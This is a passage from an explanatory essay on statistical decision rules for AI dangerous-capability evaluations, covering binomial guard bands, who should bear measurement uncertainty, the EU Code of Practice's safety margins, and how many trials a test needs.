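Since the model either solves a task or doesn't, there is no need for the normal distribution here. If the tasks are independent, the binomial distribution gives the exact probability that a model with a true rate of 20% solves c or fewer of them:

P(c or fewer) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(100−k), added up from k = 0 to k = c

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 tasks the model solves. For guarded acceptance at 5%, the testers choose the largest c that keeps this probability at or below 5%. The probability is 4.7% with c = 13 and 8.0% with c = 14, so the limit is 13. Because scores come in whole tasks, no limit gives exactly 5%.

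For guarded rejection at 5%, the testers find the lowest score that a model with a true rate of 20% would reach no more than 5% of the time. Such a model would solve 27 or more tasks 5.6% of the time, and 28 or more 3.4% of the time. A model below the threshold would reach these scores less often, so the testers can declare the threshold crossed at 28. The table gives the worst-case probability of each error. The worst case for a false pass is a model exactly at the threshold, and for a false fail it is a model just under it.

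| Rule | Pass | Fail | Worst-case false pass | Worst-case false fail | Verdict on 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 0–19 | 20–100 | 46.0% | 54.0% | Pass |
| Guarded acceptance at 5% | 0–13 | 14–100 | 4.7% | 95.3% | Fail |
| Guarded rejection at 5% | 0–27 | 28–100 | 96.6% | 3.4% | Pass (threshold not declared crossed) |
| Three verdicts, 5% each way | 0–13 | 28–100 | 4.7% | 3.4% | Undetermined |

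The score of 14 misses a pass under guarded acceptance by one task. Anthropic's old wording described this type of rule, letting a model keep its existing safeguards if it was "sufficiently below" the threshold. But it did not give the number needed to decide such a case.

This protection also fails many models that ought to pass. A model with a true rate of 15% is five points below the threshold, yet it would pass only 35% of the time under guarded acceptance, compared with 89% under simple acceptance. Guarded rejection has the opposite weakness, since a model with a true rate of 25% would pass 72% of the time. The rule with three verdicts keeps both errors below 5%, but it would return "undetermined" for 92% of tests on a model exactly at the threshold and for about 65% of tests on the model at 15%. The next section discusses who should bear the risk from this uncertainty.

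### Where the normal approximation misleads

Many testers would use the guard-band formula instead of the binomial sum, and here it would give them the wrong answer. They would calculate u from the measured 14%, which gives 3.5 points, and multiply it by 1.645 to get a guard band of 5.7 points. The acceptance limit would then be 14.3%, so the model would pass. Under the formula, the false-pass probability at this score is 4.2%, about half the exact figure of 8.0%.

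Because u shrinks as the score approaches zero, a model that scores low by luck also makes the test look more precise than it was. In the extreme case, a model solves none of 10 tasks, so its calculated u is zero and there is no guard band. Yet a model with a true success rate of 20% would solve none of 10 tasks about 11% of the time.

Calculating u at the threshold instead gives 4.0 points and an acceptance limit of 13.4%, which agrees with the exact result. But it puts the limit for guarded rejection slightly too low, at 26.6%, so 27 successes would count as crossing the threshold, and the false-fail probability would be 5.6% instead of 5%. The exact sum takes one line in a spreadsheet, so there is little reason to approximate.

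The normal distribution can also be unsuitable when testers estimate u from a few repetitions. OIML describes a laboratory that screens farm animals for nandrolone, a steroid, with a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory estimated its standard deviation at 0.20 from ten samples. Because ten samples leave the standard deviation uncertain, it used the wider t-distribution, which has a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.645. This raised the limit for a suspect sample from 2.33 to 2.37. An AI developer that repeats a whole evaluation five or ten times to see how much the score varies should make the same adjustment.

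When a grader rates a model's laboratory plan from 1 to 5, the grades move in steps, so a bell curve doesn't describe their uncertainty. UKAS works through a similar case in which an examiner compares the fading of a textile with a reference scale marked in half steps. The specification allows grades from 1.5 to 2.5, and the true grade is equally likely to be the one observed or either of its neighbours. A textile graded 2.0 certainly conforms, because its true grade must be 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5. For an observed 1.5, the true grade could be 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0, and only 1.0 is outside the specification, so the chance of a false pass is one in three.

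Even the binomial figures are exact only if the tasks are independent and the test is unbiased. If the 100 tasks are 50 pairs of near-duplicates, as in the earlier example, a limit of 13 passes any model that solves up to 6 pairs, and a model at the threshold would do that about 10% of the time. Missing tools have a larger effect. The earlier model with a true rate of 22%, whose average score fell to 16% because the testers gave it no tools, would solve 13 or fewer tasks about 25% of the time. That is well above the 5% maximum the guard band was meant to ensure, because the guard band allowed only for chance.

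### Why the rule has to come first

A developer that could choose the rule after seeing a score of 14 would have a lot of freedom, because none of the methods in this table would look unreasonable in a published report.

| Method | Highest passing score | Verdict on 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 19 | Pass |
| Guard band of 2u, with u from the score | 13 | Fail |
| Guard band of 1.645u, with u from the score | 14 | Pass |
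| Guard band of 1.645u, with u at the threshold | 13 | Fail |
| Exact binomial, 5% limit | 13 | Fail |
| Exact binomial, 10% limit | 14 | Pass |

A developer that picks a method from this list after seeing the score is in effect using the most lenient one. Its real false-pass probability at the threshold is 46%, even if it reports 5%. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that expected a pass will look harder for mistakes in a calculation that gives a fail. ILAC expects laboratories and customers to agree on the rule before measuring for much the same reason, since an item can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one.

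A policy also has to specify in advance how many repeat tests it allows and how to combine their results. Suppose a policy uses the rule with three verdicts and allows a fresh set of 100 tasks whenever the result is undetermined. A model exactly at the threshold has a 4.7% chance of passing the first time. If the policy allows one repeat and judges it on its own, the chance rises to 9%. If the developer can keep repeating until the model passes or fails, it rises to 58%, because nearly every result is undetermined and passes are slightly more common than fails among the rest. Repeats can therefore raise the overall chance of passing above 5% even though each test stays within that limit.

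Unforeseen problems can justify changing the decision rule, but only for reasons unrelated to the verdict. Some tasks may turn out to be broken, or a model may cheat in a way the scoring rule did not anticipate, and a rigid rule would force testers to accept a result they know is bad. Someone who has not seen which tasks the model solved can decide which ones are broken. The rule can also specify how to calculate the acceptance limit instead of only giving a number. If three of the 100 tasks turn out to be faulty, repeating the same 5% calculation on the remaining 97 lowers the limit from 13 to 12 without any negotiation.

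For the invented test, the written rule could be: "The model passes if a model with a true success rate of 20% would have at most a 5% chance of scoring this low or lower, by the exact binomial calculation. The threshold counts as crossed if such a model would have at most a 5% chance of scoring this high or higher. Any other result is undetermined, and the safeguards apply while the model takes one further test on new tasks. The results of both tests will be analyzed together, using a method fixed today. If the result is still undetermined, the safeguards stay." A developer who dislikes the last condition can object before it knows which of its models the condition will affect.

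## Deciding whether the regulator or the developer bears the uncertainty

The written rule for the invented test keeps the safeguards in place if the result is still undetermined after a second test, so the developer bears the uncertainty. If the rule lifted the safeguards instead, the public would bear it. The right choice depends on who has to prove what, who controls the test and who suffers if the verdict is wrong, so statistics cannot settle it.

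### Who has to prove the claim

Manufacturers and their customers have long had a convention for deciding who bears measurement uncertainty. The 1998 edition of ISO 14253-1, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted in 2003, called for suppliers and customers to agree in advance on how to handle measurements too close to a limit to show whether a part conforms. Under the standard's default rule, the uncertainty counts against whoever has to prove the claim. A supplier must meet guarded acceptance to show that a part conforms, and a customer must meet guarded rejection to send it back.

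In the invented test, with errors capped at 5%, whoever has the burden of proof therefore loses at any score from 14 to 27, which the three-verdict rule left undetermined.

The convention also makes it rare for two competent parties to contradict each other. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold and the regulator repeats the developer's test on fresh tasks. Under simple acceptance, the developer would pass the model and the regulator would fail it about a quarter of the time. If each has to prove its own claim, this would happen about once in 600 cases.

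The next table shows who bears the consequences of mistakes under each rule. It covers 100 hypothetical models with a true success rate of 15%, which should pass, and 100 with a true rate of 25%, which should fail. Each model takes one test of 100 tasks.

| Rule | Wrongly failed, of 100 models at 15% | Wrongly passed, of 100 models at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 11 | 10 |
| Guarded acceptance at 5% | 65 | Fewer than 1 |
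| Guarded rejection at 5% | Fewer than 1 | 72 |

Developers bear the harm from the mistakes in the middle column, and the public bears most of the harm from those in the right column. Simple acceptance divides the mistakes almost equally here, but not necessarily the harm, since one wrongly passed model could do far more damage than eleven delays.

In ILAC's view, a customer who asks a laboratory for a pass/fail decision takes the risk of a false pass or a false fail, because the customer specifies the decision rule. This is reasonable when the party that chooses the rule also bears the consequences. It fails when a developer tests its own model under its own policy, because the developer chooses the rule but people outside the company bear most of the harm from a false pass. For ILAC's principle to hold for AI, someone accountable to those people has to choose the rule, or at least approve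 it.

### What each rule rewards

A decision rule also affects how carefully developers test. Phillips and Krystek point out in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* that measurement uncertainty affects manufacturers economically through the rule for accepting and rejecting products. An AI developer can change its uncertainty by choosing how many tasks to run. The following figures use the same 20% threshold and 5% limit on error, and assume independent tasks.

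| Number of tasks | Guarded rejection: highest score not declared over | Chance that a model at 25% escapes | Guarded acceptance: highest passing score | Chance that a model at 15% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 (32%) | 85% | 1 (4%) | 9% |
| 100 | 27 (27%) | 72% | 13 (13%) | 35% |
| 400 | 93 (23%) | 23% | 66 (16.5%) | 82% |

Under guarded rejection, a developer that suspects its model is over the threshold has an incentive to run as few tasks as possible. Cutting the test from 400 tasks to 25 raises the chance that a model over the threshold passes from 23% to 85%, and it also saves money. Under guarded acceptance, a developer that believes its model is below the threshold has an incentive to pay for a larger test, which raises the model's chance of correctly passing from 9% to 82%. A developer whose model is over the threshold gains little by changing the test's size, because the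 rule caps the model's chance of passing at 5% for any number of tasks.

That cap covers only errors due to chance, though. The earlier model has a true rate of 22%, but its average score falls to 16% because the testers gave it no tools. Under guarded acceptance it would pass 7% of the time with 25 tasks, 25% with 100 and 64% with 400. Its chances improve because the acceptance limit rises towards the threshold as the test grows, and ends up above the model's average score. So the rule rewards developers for running many tasks but not for getting the model to do its best. If anything, it makes poor elicitation more advantageous, and a regulator who adopts guarded acceptance needs another way to deal with it.

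The parties can also disagree about the uncertainty itself. ISO (2011), a later part of the same series of standards, acknowledges that this may happen between a customer and supplier even when both follow the instructions for estimating it. In AI testing, they might disagree about whether the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks are actually 50 pairs of near-duplicates, the highest passing score under guarded acceptance drops from 13 to 10. A developer would want to treat the tasks as independent under guarded acceptance and as near-duplicates under guarded rejection, where more uncertainty helps the developer. The party that benefits from the estimate shouldn't be the only one to make it.

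### Doping tests and diesel cars

Anti-doping authorities must prove that an athlete exceeded a limit, so they allow for their own measurement uncertainty. Williams (2008) lists doping tests and food contaminant checks among the compliance decisions in which this uncertainty often causes controversy. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids one source of controversy by using the same guard band for every laboratory. According to ILAC, the agency usually bases that band on the combined results of laboratories in its external quality assessment scheme, so the band reflects what laboratories achieve in practice.

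An AI regulator could copy this by declaring the threshold crossed at a score of 28%, whatever the number of tasks, which means 28 out of 100 or 7 out of 25. A model at 25% would then go undetected 56% of the time with 25 tasks and 72% with 100, so the smaller test would no longer help it. A model just under the threshold would be wrongly declared over it 22% of the time with 25 tasks but only 3.4% with 100, which gives its developer a reason to run more. A model at 30% would still go undetected slightly more often on the smaller test, 34% of the time instead of 30%, so the policy would also need a minimum number of tasks.

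European rules for diesel cars gave manufacturers the benefit of the doubt, although the manufacturers were seeking approval to sell. The Euro 6 standard limits diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions to 80 milligrams per kilometre. Originally, cars had to meet this limit only in a laboratory. When the EU introduced road tests with portable instruments, the Commission multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor". Its 2016 regulation set the factor at 2.1 for a transitional period, allowing 168 milligrams, and then at 1.5, allowing 120. The extra 0.5 allowed for the additional uncertainty of the portable instruments, and the higher transitional factor gave manufacturers time to adapt.

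Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the regulation. In December 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the factors, ruling that the Commission had no power to change emission limits set by the legislature. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in January 2022. It held that the cities could not bring the case because the regulation did not directly concern them, and it did not decide whether the factors were lawful. By then the Commission had cut the planned factor from 1.5 to 1.43, and under rules that began to apply in 2023 it fell to 1.10, or 88 milligrams.

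The EU had introduced road tests precisely because laboratory results had been such a poor guide to emissions in traffic. That weakens one argument for the tolerance, which is that a car had already met the limit in the laboratory, so failing it on the road was more like alleging a violation than finding that compliance had not been proved. The case is a warning for AI policy, because whoever sets the margin can in effect move the threshold. A factor of 2.1 would let a model score up to 42% on the invented test. The diesel rules did at least specify how much of the final factor was for measurement uncertainty, so regulators could reduce that part as the instruments improved. If a policy combines uncertainty and time to adapt in a single figure, nobody can tell when to reduce it.

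### Why punishment and market entry call for different burdens

A speeding fine or a doping ban punishes a particular person for something they allegedly did. The authority chooses the radar or laboratory and can pay for a better one, while the driver or athlete can do little about its accuracy. An athlete who loses a season to a false result can't get it back. These are good reasons for the authority to bear the uncertainty, even though some guilty people will go unpunished.

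A developer asking to release a model without extra safeguards should bear the uncertainty. Nobody is accusing it of anything, and it profits from the release. It also controls the model, the tools and the computing budget, so it can usually reduce the uncertainty more easily than anyone else. The developer can correct a false fail after some delay by running a better test, but if it publishes a model's parameters after a false pass, it can't recall every copy.

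Both burdens of proof can apply to the same model. Suppose it scores 20 out of 100 and the developer has already released it without safeguards. The score is too high to justify the release and too low to prove that the model was over the threshold. A regulator could reasonably order the developer to add safeguards, but couldn't fine it for releasing a model over the threshold. The regulator could still fine the developer for releasing the model without the proof the policy required, because that breach doesn't depend on the model's true capability.

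It is harder to decide who should bear the uncertainty when a regulator is considering withdrawing a model from the market. Customers may have built products on the model, so a false alarm does more harm than it would have done by delaying release. But if the burden of proof moved to the regulator on the day of release, developers would have a reason to release early. A regulator could instead require credible new evidence, such as a much higher score with better tools, before asking the developer to show again that the model is below the threshold. That would protect customers from constant retesting without making the regulator prove that the model had crossed the threshold.

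### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU has put the burden of uncertainty on developers but has not specified how large that burden is. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published in July 2025, applies to models that pose systemic risk. Its Measure 4.1 requires developers that sign the Code to define "systemic risk tiers" for each of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers are a type of capability threshold and must be measurable. At least one must be higher than the model has reached.

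The developer then applies its criteria, with a safety margin, to determine whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it determines that they are, so an inconclusive result is not enough. This works like guarded acceptance, but the Code applies it to the overall risk. A model that has reached a tier can still go on the market if safeguards make the risk acceptable, and the margin must also allow for doubt about the safeguards.

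Measure 4.1 requires the margin to account for more than chance. It must also cover possible changes, such as capability gains after the assessment; the reliability of the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments"; and safeguards that people might get around or switch off. The reference to historical accuracy is particularly useful because it gives developers a reason to track how accurate their past assessments were. If users repeatedly got more capability out of a company's earlier models than its own tests had found, the company should widen its margin for the next one.

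The Code does not specify the size of the margin or a maximum probability of a false pass. The margin must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. In the invented test, a developer that allowed only for chance would subtract about 7 points from the 20% threshold, giving an acceptance limit of 13%. Another might also subtract 6 points for tools its testers may have failed to supply and 3 for improvements before the next assessment, giving a limit of about 4%. (Adding the allowances is crude, but it shows the scale of the difference.) Either developer could call its margin appropriate. The model that scored 14% would fail under both limits, but one that scored 10% would pass under the first and fail under the second.

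METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much the Code's wording leaves open. It is a template based mainly on the Code, and METR does not present it as an ideal policy. It repeats the sources of uncertainty but gives no figure for the margin. Its cyber tier is measurable because a model reaches it by solving, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For harmful manipulation, METR left the tier's definition blank for developers to fill in, although the Code requires one.

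For biological and chemical weapons, the template uses existing models as a reference. Several developers had already taken precautions with these models because they could not be sure that the models were below a similar threshold. The template presumes that any model with similar scores on the relevant tests has reached the tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, indicates otherwise. This places the uncertainty on the developer without requiring an exact estimate of it. The weakness is that the judgments about the reference models were themselves cautious guesses, so a developer could be held to a standard based on a capability level that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

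The Code lets a model qualify for lighter treatment, including an exemption from independent external evaluation, if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, its benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Suppose the reference model solved 14 of 100 tasks. The expanded uncertainty of the difference between two such scores is about 10 points, so a developer who ignored the word "negligible" could argue that a model scoring 23 was not measurably more capable. But the Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error in the comparison. Together, the two phrases should mean that a benchmark this noisy can't support the exemption.

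### Who checks the margin

The developer sets the criteria, chooses the margin and makes the determination. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but considers it critical that they define their criteria in advance so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. However, a developer that fixes its tiers in advance but describes its margin only as "appropriate" can still adjust the margin after seeing the scores.

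Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too, but the Code does not require them to approve the margin. If a developer searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, but it must count the lack of an outside check as additional uncertainty. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but without a figure it is hard to know how much uncertainty to add.

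The developer has to give details of its margins to the EU's AI Office, which would be the natural body to compare margins across companies. A model does not need the office's approval before release. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting doubted the office's capacity. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for continuing guidance on how to comply. Outsiders will find checking harder, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny.

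From August 2026, the AI Act gives the Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose models. A developer must justify its margin to release a model, but in a dispute over a fine, the Commission would have to show that the developer broke its obligations. That is difficult when the only standard is that the margin be "appropriate". The vague standard therefore helps developers with thin margins, even in a system designed to make developers bear the uncertainty. The AI Office could fix much of this by publishing a default, such as a 5% maximum probability of a false pass with a separate allowance for under-elicitation, and letting developers depart from it if they explain why.

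### The cost of false fails

Developers have a serious objection to bearing the uncertainty. Guarded acceptance with 100 tasks wrongly fails most models whose true rate is 15%. Each false fail may delay a useful product, which would hurt both the company and the patients or businesses that would have used it. A firm that can afford only 25 tasks is also much less likely to get a model with that true rate passed than a rival that can afford 400, even if the two models are equally safe.

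Part of the reply is that a false fail need not mean a ban. If the developer has to monitor certain requests or check some users' identities, most customers can keep using the model as before. The Code encourages developers to find safeguards that target dangerous uses and preserve beneficial ones, such as biomedical research. The better they do this, the less a false fail harms legitimate users. The reply is much weaker for a threshold that requires a halt to development.

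The Code allows small firms to give less detail in their reports and to ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, but it does not give them a smaller safety margin. That is right, since a model's danger does not depend on the size of the company that made it. Shared test sets and public funding for evaluations would help small firms without passing the risk to the public. Few small firms are likely to be affected at present. The drafting chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, and a company that can pay for a training run of more than 10^25 operations can usually pay for an evaluation with more than 25 tasks. But the chairs also cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed that compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

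Developers have a stronger case when they object to double counting. ILAC notes that the limits in published standards often include a guard band, in which case laboratories don't need to add another. Suppose policymakers believe the danger begins at a success rate of 30%, and set the threshold at 20% to allow for poor elicitation. If the developer must then subtract another 6 points for poor elicitation, lowering the limit to 14%, it has to allow for the same uncertainty twice. A policy can avoid this by stating which uncertainties the threshold already covers. It should still require a guard band for the rest, including chance variation, which a developer can reduce by running more trials.

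## Choosing how many trials to run

A guard band makes false passes rare, but on a small test it also fails many models that are below the threshold. Running more trials reduces both errors, but trials can take a lot of compute. A single attempt at the simulated 32-step cyberattack described earlier has a budget of 100 million tokens, so 135 attempts could use 13.5 billion. Testers therefore need to work out the minimum number of trials beforehand.

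### Sampling plans

Almost a century ago, factory inspectors had a method for choosing how many items to test. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), by the Bell Laboratories researchers Dodge and Romig, used probability theory to protect buyers from defective batches with as little inspection as possible. The US military applied the approach to bullets in the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) was mandatory for the US armed services, and the current international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026).

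The simplest sampling plan is a pair of numbers, (n, c). The inspector checks n items and accepts the batch if no more than c are defective. In a test for a dangerous capability, each task the model solves counts as a defect, and c is the acceptance limit as a number of tasks. In the invented test, guarded acceptance passed a model that solved 13 or fewer of 100 tasks, which is the plan (100, 13).

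NIST stresses that a sampling plan is meant to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its quality. A model that solves 2 of 100 tasks passes whether its true success rate is 1% or 5%, and the testers don't need to know which. They need enough trials to separate models that should pass from models that shouldn't.

### The operating characteristic curve

The *operating characteristic curve* of a plan shows how well the plan does this by plotting the probability that a model passes against the model's true success rate, p. For independent trials, each point comes from the binomial sum that gave the limit of 13, with n in place of 100 and p in place of 20%. Four points show the shape of the curve for (100, 13).

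| True success rate | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 87.6% |
| 15% | 34.7% |
| 20% (the threshold) | 4.7% |

All the models in the first three rows should pass. The plan does well at 5%, tolerably at 10% and badly at 15%. A perfect test would pass every model below the 20% threshold and none at or above it, so its curve would drop straight from 100% to zero at 20%. Real curves fall gradually, and adding trials makes them steeper.

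To design a plan, testers choose two points that the curve should go through, one for a capability that should nearly always pass and one for a capability that should nearly never pass. Setting a maximum probability of error for each gives two equations in n and c. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* notes that these equations have no simple, direct solution, but a short computer program can search for values of n and c that work.

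Suppose a model at 10% should fail no more than 5% of the time, and a model at the 20% threshold should pass no more than 5% of the time. With 134 tasks, no limit meets both conditions. A limit of 19 would pass the model at the threshold 5.3% of the time, and a limit of 18 would fail the model at 10% 7.6% of the time. With 135 tasks and a limit of 19, the figures are 4.9% and 4.8%, so (135, 19) is the smallest plan that works. (Because the limit has to be a whole number, 136 to 140 tasks would each narrowly miss one of the targets. A developer that runs a few extra tasks for safety needs to repeat the calculation.)

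The new limit is 14.1% of the tasks, so a model that solved 14% would now pass. The model that solved 14 out of 100 still fails, because adding 35 tasks after seeing a score is a different procedure with different error rates, which a later section discusses.

Even this plan passes a model with a true rate of 15% only 44% of the time. The design guarantees performance at the two chosen points but not for models between them.

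### How the two points determine the cost

The table keeps the threshold at 20% and both errors at 5%, and moves the other point closer. The last two rows are approximate.

| Rate that should nearly always pass | Smallest number of tasks | Highest passing score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| 10% | 135 | 19 (14.1%) |
| 15% | 624 | 108 (17.3%) |
| 18% | About 4,200 | About 19.0% |
| 19% | About 17,000 | About 19.5% |

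The number of tasks grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap takes about four times as many. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂ and both errors are 5%, a good approximation is

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₂ − p₁)]²

For 10% and 20%, the formula gives 133 trials, two fewer than the exact answer. The formula relies on the normal distribution, and Bowyer et al. (2025), in *Position*, found that error bars based on that distribution are usually far too narrow when a language-model test has fewer than a few hundred data points. Testers can use the formula to plan a budget and the exact sum to set the limit.

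No feasible test can reliably separate 19% from 20%, so someone has to decide which models below the threshold may fail. That decision affects the developer much more than the public. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, show why with a batch of 1,000 parts. The buyer wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting a batch in which 3% of the parts are defective. Inspectors can meet that limit by checking 75 parts and allowing no defects, checking 170 and allowing two, or checking 325 and allowing six. But if the factory's normal defect rate is 0.45%, the 75-part plan rejects 29% of its batches and the 170-part plan rejects about 4%.

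The plans (14, 0), (50, 5) and (135, 19) all pass a model at the threshold less than 5% of the time, but their chances of passing a model at 10% are about 23%, 62% and 95%, respectively. A policy can therefore fix the threshold and the maximum false-pass probability and let the developer choose the number of tasks, provided the developer commits to that number before testing.

The 5% figures are a convention. Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, objected to choosing two quality levels and two risks in this way unless the risks depend on batch size and other circumstances. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of batch size is probably its number of users. A false pass could do far more harm for a model with a hundred million users than for a research prototype, and there is no obvious reason to accept the same 5% risk for both.

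### Claims that a capability is absent

Developers often want to report that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided test. They examine when testers can conclude from the number of successes in a given number of independent trials that the true success rate is below a threshold, which is guarded acceptance in the terms used here. They derive exact tests for small samples, curves showing how often each test would reach the right conclusion, and corrections for testing several capabilities at once. They also give a procedure for stopping a test early that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

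Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published evaluations and report that several widely cited ones were too small, or statistically underpowered, for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. In the invented test, for example, a model could not pass at the 5% level with 13 tasks or fewer, even if it solved none, because a model at the threshold would solve none of 13 tasks 5.5% of the time. With 14 tasks, that probability falls to 4.4%, so a model that solved none could pass. After 10 attempts at the simulated cyberattack with no completions, testers could say with 95% confidence only that the true completion rate was below about 26%.

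Lower thresholds need much larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that bringing the false-pass probability below 5% takes 299 harmless responses in a row if the threshold is a harm rate of 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. (Red-teaming means attacking a model to see whether it will produce harmful output.) AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for the 1% threshold, but a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. None of the eight test sets in the paper's comparison had more than 2,100 prompts, too few for the 0.1% threshold. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, assumed these harm rates instead of measuring them, so the figures show only whether a test set is large enough and don't measure any model's safety.

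Running 299 trials also protects only the public, and a test that rarely fails models well below the threshold needs many more. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, has about a 78% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 299 trials and failing. It takes about 3,100 trials, with a limit of around 22 harmful responses, to keep both the chance of failing this model and the chance of passing a model with a true rate of 1% to 5%. Any rule that allows no harmful responses is simple to explain, but more trials make it more likely to fail a model that is well below the threshold.

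Tests with human participants need even more care. An uplift study, for example, compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends planning such studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety (95% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model makes no difference (a 5% significance level). Behavioural scientists more often use 80% power, which would miss an effect of that size one time in five.

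In the earlier laboratory example, novices succeeded 20% of the time with the new model, compared with 15% with today's tools and 5% with the tools of 2021. At this standard, by the usual approximation, detecting the rise from 5% takes about 100 people per group, and detecting the rise from 15% takes about 1,250 per group. The baseline that a policy chooses therefore affects whether testing for the threshold is feasible.

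A study that is too small will usually find "no significant difference", whatever the model can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore calls for equivalence testing before claiming that a model is safe. Researchers choose in advance a range of effects too small to matter, then must show that the true effect lies within it. Under this test, as with guarded acceptance, a study with too few participants fails to support the safety claim instead of appearing to confirm it.

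### Where the comparison with factories breaks down

Several assumptions behind the factory method are weaker for AI models. A batch of bullets contains separate objects, some of them defective, whereas a model is a single object that testers try many times. Its "defect rate" therefore depends on which tasks the testers choose and how they run them.

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors picked their sample at random. AI testers rarely have a defined population of tasks to draw from, so they write the tasks they can think of or reuse a published set. As a result, they tend to confuse accuracy on a fixed benchmark with accuracy across the larger population of similar questions, which NIST treats as separate quantities. If a policy defines its threshold on a fixed set of 135 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no sampling error, and the only chance variation comes from the model behaving differently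 on different attempts. If the threshold concerns a wider class of tasks, the choice of tasks also adds error, and the binomial calculation is valid only if the 135 tasks are a fair sample of that class.

Testers can restore part of the random draw by assembling a pool of perhaps 1,000 tasks and choosing 135 with a random number generator. If they make one attempt at each, the calculation works for the pool even when some tasks are much harder than others. But neither the calculation nor additional trials can show that the pool resembles real attacks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that a standardised test score predicts performance on other questions from the same set, but real-world tasks do not come from such sets.

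Independence is a separate problem. Suppose a developer has only 27 tasks, attempts each of them five times and reports 135 trials. If the model always solves the same tasks and never solves the others, the repeats add nothing, and the test is worth 27 trials. Kaur uses a standard correction called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, usually between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With five attempts per task and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 135 attempts have an effective sample size of about 45. To reach an effective sample size of 135, the developer would need 405 attempts, five on each of 81 tasks. The same formula applies to groups of different tasks built from one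 template.

The effective sample size is useful for planning, but it is an approximation, and Kaur advises against using it in an exact binomial calculation. It is better to model the groups directly. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a statistical framework for this, *HiBayES*, which accounts for the layered structure of complex evaluations. Either way, testers need an estimate of ρ, which they can get from a pilot run with a model they have already tested.

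Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic's documentation reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the documentation did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers could therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, although responses are what users receive. If an expert tries a hundred ways to get past a model's defences, adapting each attempt to the last, the whole series is one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what the expert learned.

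Some of the factory standards also depend on a long production run. ISO designed its main sampling scheme for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. ISO says the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected batches leads the producer to keep average quality up, and inspectors tighten or relax their checks according to the producer's recent record. Developers do release models in series, but each new model is supposed to be more capable than the last, so a run of correct passes is weak evidence about the next model, which is closer to an isolated batch. For isolated batches, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the previous edition, told users to consult the operating characteristic curves to find a plan with the protection they wanted, or to use a companion standard organised around the worst quality a buyer will tolerate. An AI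 policy should choose its plan in one of these ways and not copy one from the main tables.

The two-point design is still useful despite these differences. Policymakers using it must name a capability that should pass and one that should not, and it shows whether a proposed test could tell them apart before any money is spent. When related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, the calculated number of trials is best treated as a minimum. The complications of AI testing usually increase the number of tasks needed, so they don't justify a developer's plan to run 25 tasks when the calculation gives 135.

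More tasks do not help, however, when testers fail to bring out a capability that the model has. A larger test can then make a false pass more likely, as with the earlier model tested without its tools. Dodge and Romig did not account for this kind of error because they assumed that an inspector who examines a defective part always finds the defect.

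## Correcting for tests that understate what a model can do

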